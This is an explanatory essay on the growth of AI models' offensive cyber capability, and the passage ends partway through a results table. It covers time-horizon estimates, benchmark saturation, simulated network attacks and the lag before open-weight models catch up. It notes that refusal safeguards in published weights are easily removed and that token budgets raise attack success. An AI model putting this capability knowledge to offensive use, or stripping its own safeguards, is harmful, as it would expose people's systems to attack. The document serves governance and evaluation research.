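# How fast AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is improving, and whether governance can act before it spreads to models no one can withdraw

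## The argument and the terms it uses

AI models have become much better at finding security weaknesses in software and using them to break into computer systems. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep them on servers they control, where they can monitor use, block requests and switch a model off. Other companies publish their models for anyone to download, after which nobody can withdraw the copies. The best of these models reach the same level of skill within months. Some people conclude that governments and developers have a short and shrinking time to act before the harm occurs. Their argument uses terms from computer security and machine learning.

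### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All large programs contain mistakes. Most do little damage, but some let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. A mistake of this kind is a vulnerability, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as a weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm. (Their report surveys the research on AI risks for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts.)

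Vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the US company Anthropic, gives examples that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found that spring. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for good security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the fault. The maintainers have since fixed both.

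An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, since a tester may be able to crash a program without being able to use the crash to gain access or control. A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to do both. Defenders want this capability too, because they have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it.

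Software companies fix vulnerabilities with patches. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a patch as code that a company distributes to repair a problem in a program it has already released. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and NIST says many organisations cannot or do not patch adequately, partly because patching takes resources and can interrupt service. Attackers can therefore use old vulnerabilities on unpatched machines, as well as new ones that the software's makers have yet to discover. Security researchers call these undiscovered vulnerabilities zero-days, because the makers have had zero days to fix them.

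### Who holds the model

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run a copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users type into an app or connect their own software to the developer's service, and every request passes through machines the developer controls. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are examples. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, run, modify and pass on. Recent examples are GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all from Chinese companies. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most come without the training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences.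 This doesn't affect the argument here, because the weights are enough to run the model.

Publishing a model's weights has advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, listed them in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, pay only for the computing, and build on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights. But the provider's inability to change or withdraw the model is also the main source of the risk.

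Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers build some of them into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the weights and include monitoring, filters that catch dangerous requests or answers, and bans on abusive accounts. A closed model can have both kinds. When someone runs a published model on their own hardware, the outside safeguards no longer apply, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily undo the refusal training.

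A model that can be withdrawn also becomes permanently impossible to withdraw once its weights are published. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the model in October 2026 and published its weights in November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the few weeks between, Moonshot could still have withdrawn it.

### The frontier and how testers measure it

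The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date, so a statement about "frontier capability" needs a date. Frontier models are not always available to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software, and said it did not plan a general release. When testers say that an open-weight model has caught up, they mean that it performs as well as some earlier closed model. The lag is the number of months between the two releases.

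A model's apparent capability depends on how the tester runs it. On its own, a model only produces output in reply to input. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can run a program, read the result and try something else. A token budget limits how long the model can work by capping the text it may process and produce in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

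The scaffold and the token budget both make a large difference. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI gave models a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens for each short task so that it could compare newer models with older ones. AISI says this understates what the models can do. Without the token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that the testers could no longer calculate the measure they wanted. For longer exercises on simulated networks, they allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that the models would probably have done better still with more. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 at the advertised price, so many attackers could afford one. Bengio and colleagues add that outside teams have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

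### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The offensive cyber capability of the frontier is rising fast.
2. Open-weight models reach each level of that capability after a short lag.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can correct or withdraw the model for all its users.
4. In attackers' hands the capability does serious harm, given the defences of the day.
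5. Measures that must come before release take longer to put in place than the lag allows.

Therefore the time for preventive governance is short and shrinking.

Preventive governance means steps that work only if taken before a model's weights are public. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, let outside auditors test the model, release it to small groups first, or decide not to publish it. A government can require any of these. Patching software, keeping backups and prosecuting criminals remain possible after publication, so the conclusion does not apply to them.

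Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of capability today, an open-weight model matches it in six months, and a law on publishing such models takes eighteen months to pass and enforce. If legislators start today, the law will take effect a year too late. To be on time, they would have had to start a year before any model had the capability, relying on a forecast.

For a level of capability that no model has reached yet, the deadline for preventive measures is the date when the frontier reaches it, plus the lag before models that no one can withdraw reach it too. Faster progress at the frontier brings that date forward, and a narrower gap between the frontier and those models shortens the lag, so either one moves the deadline closer. If the frontier has already reached the level, the only time left to act is the remainder of the lag, which shrinks every month.

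The other premises explain why the deadline matters. If developers could recall published weights, they could correct a missed deadline later. If attackers could do little with the capability, missing the deadline would do little harm. The qualifier "given the defences of the day" is needed because a model's danger depends on the systems it is used against. A model that could do great damage this year might do little in five years if maintainers have by then fixed the vulnerabilities it can find.

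### What kind of claim each premise is

The speed of the frontier and the length of the lag are measurements. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and in July it put the lag at four to seven months. Both figures depend on choices, such as which tasks to set and how large a budget to allow, and both describe the past. The testers who fitted the doubling curve say it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and those who measured the lag warn that it doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps at the frontier. The argument depends on both trends continuing for a while, so it is partly a forecast.

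Nobody can recall published weights, because they are files that people can copy. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Better techniques may one day produce safeguards that are harder to remove, but the copies already in circulation would remain.

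Whether the capability does serious harm is a judgement, because the evidence is incomplete and someone has to decide how much harm counts as serious. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. They were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection. Their report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't settle the question for later models. Laboratory tests can't fully settle it either, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

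The claim that preventive measures take too long is also a judgement. It starts from public records of how long past laws and company programmes took, but someone still has to judge whether the next one will be as slow and which measures have to come before release.

### Who has made the argument, and who disagrees

Different bodies have made different parts of the argument, and AISI comes closest to making all of it. Its testers measured the lag and called it a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have the same capability without the safeguards. They also described the risk from publishing highly capable models as irreversible. Their advice is mostly for those defenders, who they say should invest in basic security now and use AI to help. On publication, they speak of balancing benefits against security and do not call for a ban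 on open weights.

Bengio and colleagues supply the premise that release is irreversible. They think developers should evaluate the risks before publishing weights, but they recommend no particular policy. They also describe an approach that can count against the argument, which is to consider only a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing models. If an equally capable model is already public, another adds little risk. But they warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases, even when each looked acceptable on its own.

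Anthropic has made the point about timing most bluntly, writing in April 2026 that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years, while frontier models would probably advance substantially within months. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about the alternatives, which is a good reason to compare its forecasts with a government institute's tests. Outside the industry, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a commentary on the April announcement, stresses how hard it is to reduce the risks of such capabilities before they spread widely.

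Whether it is too late to act depends on which level of capability one most wants to keep from spreading. Some people think it is already too late, and for one level they are right. In December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, performs comparably on three new simulated networks to Claude Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026. No preventive measure can now keep that level from attackers. The same is not true of higher levels. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither model completed the institute's hardest network, which two newer closed models from OpenAI have completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will probably reach the present closed frontier in 2027.

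Others think the danger is overstated. They could cite *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a July 2026 joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. But four months later, Moonshot published the weights of the much stronger K3.1 Pro. A better reason for doubt is that the simulated networks have no active human defenders. Martin quotes the institute's caution that success on them doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

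## How long a task AI can complete, and how quickly that length doubles

The first premise of the argument is that frontier models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. To check it, testers need a scale on which they can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. Many use human time. They find out how long various tasks take a human expert, then look for the task length at which a model starts to fail. That length is the model's time horizon or, when all the tasks are about security, its cyber time horizon. Percentage scores work less well because a score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were, and once models score near 100% on one set of tasks, testers have to move to a harder set and lose the comparison.

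The research non-profit METR developed the method for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to security. It appeals partly because outsiders can understand the result. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, pointed out that a policymaker can understand what it means for a model to complete a six-minute attack task half the time, and can then ask what it would take for models to complete tasks of an hour or a day.

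### How testers calculate a time horizon

Testers first collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long each one takes experts. METR's 2026 suite had 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five larger research-engineering problems, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. When several experts complete the same task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

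Next, the testers run the model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the testers fit a curve to the decline. The usual choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which amounts to a simple rule:

odds of success = (H ÷ L)^k

Here L is the length of the task, H is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance.

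Suppose a model has a horizon of 64 minutes at 50% success, and k is 1. Its odds of success are 8 to 1 (89%) on an 8-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 256-minute task. On a 16-minute task they are 4 to 1 (80%), so the same model has a horizon of only 16 minutes at 80% success. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check which threshold the testers used.

Which threshold matters more depends on who is using the model. Someone who leaves it working unsupervised needs it to be reliable. An attacker who can fail without consequences may not, because five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, produce at least one success 97% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders, but a 50% success rate can still be useful to a patient attacker.

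A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about three hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. It doesn't mean the model can do everything an expert can do in that time. AISI cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

### From a horizon to a doubling time

To measure progress, testers calculate the horizon of each successive frontier model and plot it against the model's release date. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, it follows the formula

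H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and testers get the doubling time from its slope.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubles every eight months, it will reach 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after one year and a little over two hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes, after one year and more than nine hours after two.

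Both doubling times in this example are estimates that the institute made within three months of each other.

### AISI's estimates

AISI calculates its horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks require skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months at 80% success, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

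A doubling time is estimated from a curve fitted to all the models in a chosen period, and there are so few frontier models that a few strong ones at the end can change the estimate considerably. The drop from 8 to 4.7 months therefore doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. To see how much the February estimate depended on any single model, AISI recalculated it with each one left out in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, those limits give a horizon of between 84 and 122 minutes after a year. Even a doubling time of 5.0 months is much faster than the November estimate of 8.

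Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI estimates that six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the testers removed the token cap.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. At the faster of the two rates, 16 minutes would grow to about 39 minutes in that time, but Mythos Preview completed tasks more than ten times as long. The comparison is rough because individual models, including Sonnet 4.5, can fall above or below the fitted curve, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of starting point. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier rate or the start of a faster one.

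### Lyptus Research and METR

The most detailed estimate from outside government grew out of a research note that Sean Peters wrote mainly to learn the method. In the July note, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), he tested models from the previous five years on five existing sets of security tasks, which were estimated to take humans from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, and that the task length models could complete at that rate doubled about every five months.

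Peters himself listed the note's weaknesses that November. Each model had only one try at each task. Most of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and few were measured by timing professionals. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Such competitions cover only a narrow part of what attackers do.

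His work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, which Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, describes as a not-for-profit AI safety group based in Australia. Its 2026 study fixed much of this. The team used 291 tasks, adding real vulnerabilities in real software to the competition puzzles, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. According to the results quoted in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026), the doubling time was 9.8 months across frontier models released since 2019, and 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours at 50% success, above both trend lines.

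The longer trend starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of 30 seconds according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Going from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours takes about 8.6 doublings, or one roughly every 9.8 months over seven years. Progress sped up during that period, so the doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than this average.

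METR's work on software shows the same change. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By May 2026, AISI calculated from METR's results that the software horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

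| Estimate | Skill | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Cyber | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Frontier models to that date | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026, in Clark | Cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026, in Clark | Cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
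| METR data, in AISI, May 2026 | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The 2026 estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about four to six months. The three groups used different tasks and different human experts, so their agreement is some evidence that the range is right. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated measurements would be, because the groups tested many of the same models and used much the same method, and a fault in that method could bias all the estimates in the same direction.

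### What happens if the human times are wrong

Task length here means how long people take to complete a task, which testers often have to estimate. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which most affect the newest models' horizons.

A horizon estimate also depends on whom the testers count as an expert. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an estimate based on solving times from teams in a hacking competition. The estimate changed with the share of top teams that the researchers counted as experts. The very best teams solve problems faster, so counting only them as experts makes each problem a shorter task and gives a model that solves it a shorter horizon.

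Some of these errors affect the horizon without affecting the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at METR's recent pace. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

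An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose testers record that the horizon rose from one hour to eight in 14 months, which is three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the tasks they recorded as eight hours would really take a typical expert sixteen, the horizon doubled four times, or once every 3.5 months. If those tasks would really take four hours, it doubled twice, or once every seven months. METR's stronger experts may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. AISI's guessed times could be wrong in either direction.

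Multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount, although the standard curve assumes it does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used METR's data, from 228 tasks and 26 models, to estimate how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty hardly rose between about two minutes and half an hour, but elsewhere it rose much as the standard curve assumes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore far easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

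If security tasks have a similar flat stretch, it could explain some of the speed-up in the cyber estimates, because horizons were passing through that range, which includes both six and 16 minutes, in 2025. Progress should then have slowed once models got past half an hour. Instead, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed tasks of eight hours and more in spring 2026. A flat stretch might therefore have exaggerated the growth in 2025, but it can't explain the later results.

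### Budgets and refusals

A model's measured horizon depends on how many tokens testers let it use, as well as on how long the tasks take humans. Lyptus gave its models two million tokens per task. Raising the limit to ten million, with no change to the model, increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months.

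Part of that gain may be luck. According to an unofficial summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the team re-ran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, and a model that retries its failures will pass a few by chance even on the old budget. Luck is unlikely to explain a threefold increase, though, and other tests also show smaller gains from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of one set of security challenges when its spending stopped at $0.80, and 86.4% with the full $2.10.

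AISI found in its longer exercises that recent models gain disproportionately from bigger token budgets. A fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore holds back the newest models most, and the measured curve is flatter than it would be if each model had the budget it could use. The Lyptus team drew a similar conclusion from its own result, saying it was probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

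Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the tests in *Beyond Success Rate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4%, far below the older GPT-5.5 at 94.1%, because it refused 90.6% of the attempts. It succeeded on every attempt it did not refuse, but those tasks may have been easier than the rest, so its score without refusals could be below 100%. Plotting the 9.4% on a graph of capability over time would falsely show a collapse. The model still has the ability despite the refusals, and in an open-weight model the refusals may not last.

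### When models solve nearly everything

The current doubling time is hard to measure, mainly because the tests have become too easy. They are saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models it has tested solve almost all of its long tasks.

To find a horizon, testers need to see where a model begins to fail. If it never fails, a horizon of 200 hours fits the results better than one of 20 hours, because it makes a perfect score more likely. Longer horizons fit better still, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. This is why AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models it tested without a token cap. With the cap, the models sometimes fail, so AISI can calculate horizons, but the estimates are still very uncertain at the upper end.

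The small number of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. A model that can solve 80% of all security tasks longer than eight hours would solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time. A model that can solve only 61% of them would still do so about one time in twenty. Solving six out of six is therefore strong evidence that a model can do much of this work, but it gives only a rough idea of how reliable the model is across all such tasks.

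The same thing had already happened to METR's software tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success to be about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at a doubling every 4.2 months, so the model could have been on the trend or well ahead of it. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative.

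Suppose growth did speed up in the spring of 2026. The next model might have had a horizon of 15 hours on the old trend, or 60 hours on a faster one. Either model would pass nearly everything on a test whose longest tasks take 12 hours. Testers could see that a model had done better than they expected, but they couldn't measure by how much, so they couldn't estimate the new doubling time. A year later, the successors of both models would still score near 100%, and anyone looking only at the scores might conclude that progress had stopped.

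Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. The best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 94.1% on the hard version of the tasks in *Beyond Success Rate*.

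Scores would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again even if a model's ability grew at a constant rate, so the shape of this curve doesn't by itself show a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown. At first nearly all the tasks are too hard. Scores rise quickly as the model's ability passes through the range where most of the tasks lie, then level off because few are left to solve. The rise from 82% to 94% amounts to about five tasks out of 40, and no improvement after that, however large, could add more than two or three.

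Models may also have seen the answers to public tests, because competition puzzles and their solutions are on the internet, where developers collect training data. The published history of Cybench includes corrections to some older scores for this reason. Irregular therefore also keeps a private set of tasks. On the hardest of these, which require chaining several vulnerabilities together or working out undocumented protocols, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Memorised answers can't easily explain that rise, but Irregular acknowledges that better scaffolds can explain some of it, because its testers changed their tools as well as the models over the period.

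### Measuring past the ceiling

Researchers can still compare models after a test becomes saturated by combining it with harder ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pooled about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The index uses easier tests to distinguish between older models and harder tests to distinguish between newer ones. Because some models took the same tests, all of them can be placed on one scale.

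On the index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3–13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1–5 months). The difference between them became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use real vulnerabilities in widely used software. Some commentators had argued in the spring that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI explains that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests these commentators relied on, and that some of the published scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

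The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be hard to determine, because faulty tasks may put it well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models have to use a given vulnerability to run their own code on the target. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a full score. A reader who assumed the maximum was 100% would think a model at 60% had much more room to improve than it does.

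The index confirms that both models were above trend and gives a rough size for the jump, which AISI's own tasks could not. It is only partly independent evidence, since it includes AISI's tasks and some results from Lyptus. It also mostly measures how well models write exploits, which is one half of offensive capability. The other half is finding vulnerabilities in source code. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for that and thought that models before Mythos Preview were already very good at it. Two models are also too few to establish a new trend, so the index leaves open whether the pace has changed for good.

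METR has since extended its scale with a new suite, which has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

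The difference has to do with training. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result. Much of offensive security can be checked this way, because a computer can detect whether a program crashed or whether the model retrieved the hidden text. So exploit-writing is probably among the skills still improving quickly, while choosing a target or deciding how much risk of discovery to accept seems closer to the work at which models lag. None of these time-horizon tests measures how well models make such decisions.

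Testers will find it hard to keep up by writing longer tasks. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, so a suite that ends at 12 hours would have to reach about 70 hours a year later to stay as demanding. To time a 70-hour task properly, several experts would each have to spend most of two working weeks on it. AISI said in May that it was building tougher tests of another kind, including new simulated networks that a model has to attack from end to end. By December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest of them.

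## Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tougher tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. A real attacker often starts on an unimportant machine and has to work out the network's layout, move between machines and recover from mistakes before reaching anything valuable. AISI notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that such an operation can take human experts hours, days or weeks. Capture-the-flag puzzles test the separate skills, but not whether a model can carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the ones before it.

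Long plans are hard because small failure rates compound. If a model had one try at each of 32 steps and a 95% chance of success at each, it would finish the attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. In practice a model can usually retry a step, so success depends largely on whether it notices a mistake and has enough of its token budget left to fix it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair errors they caused themselves.

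AISI's own results show the same gap. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the institute's expert-level single tasks but finished none of its ten attempts at a simulated attack.

### The three ranges

That attack was on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. AISI left a weak route for models to find in both simulations, and models start with access to the network. The testers count how many steps a model completes and record whether it reaches the end.

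Zero Energy, which AISI announced in December 2026, is harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in.

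### Seven models in eighteen months

AISI used The Last Ones and Cooling Tower to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each generation outperformed the one before it at the same token budget. With 10 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

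Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, and the testers saw no plateau. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which is consistent with the average of 16 that AISI later reported. To get this improvement, the person running the model needed money for more tokens but no extra technical skill.

The gains were logarithmic, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of steps. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so Opus 4.6 gained a little under two steps per doubling. At that rate, the next two steps would require about another 100 million tokens, and the two after that about another 200 million. An attacker can therefore keep making progress by using more tokens, but each step takes more than the last.

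Step counts overstate how close the models came to finishing. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about six of the 14 hours it then allowed for the whole attack (43%). The last ten steps would take the other eight hours, about three times as long per step. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

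### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best earlier run. It did not finish Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of that range, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

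GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in the May update. In the same update, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the weights saved during training) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Seven months later, two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 runs successfully and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected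 it to stay difficult for some time.

The newer model was also much cheaper to run. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, so those five hours shouldn't be compared, as they were in some coverage, with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. The range therefore can't be placed on a scale of human time, as the other ranges can, and AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

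How the models solved Zero Energy may matter more than how fast they did it. AISI describes them forming hypotheses about the network, testing them by experiment and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model can follow a planted route partly by recognising a familiar kind of weakness, but that was not enough on Zero Energy.

### How much ten attempts can show

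A result of 3 out of 10 gives a rough estimate of a model's true success rate on a range, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about one in forty such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about equally rarely. The intervals for the other results, calculated the same way, are below.

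| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
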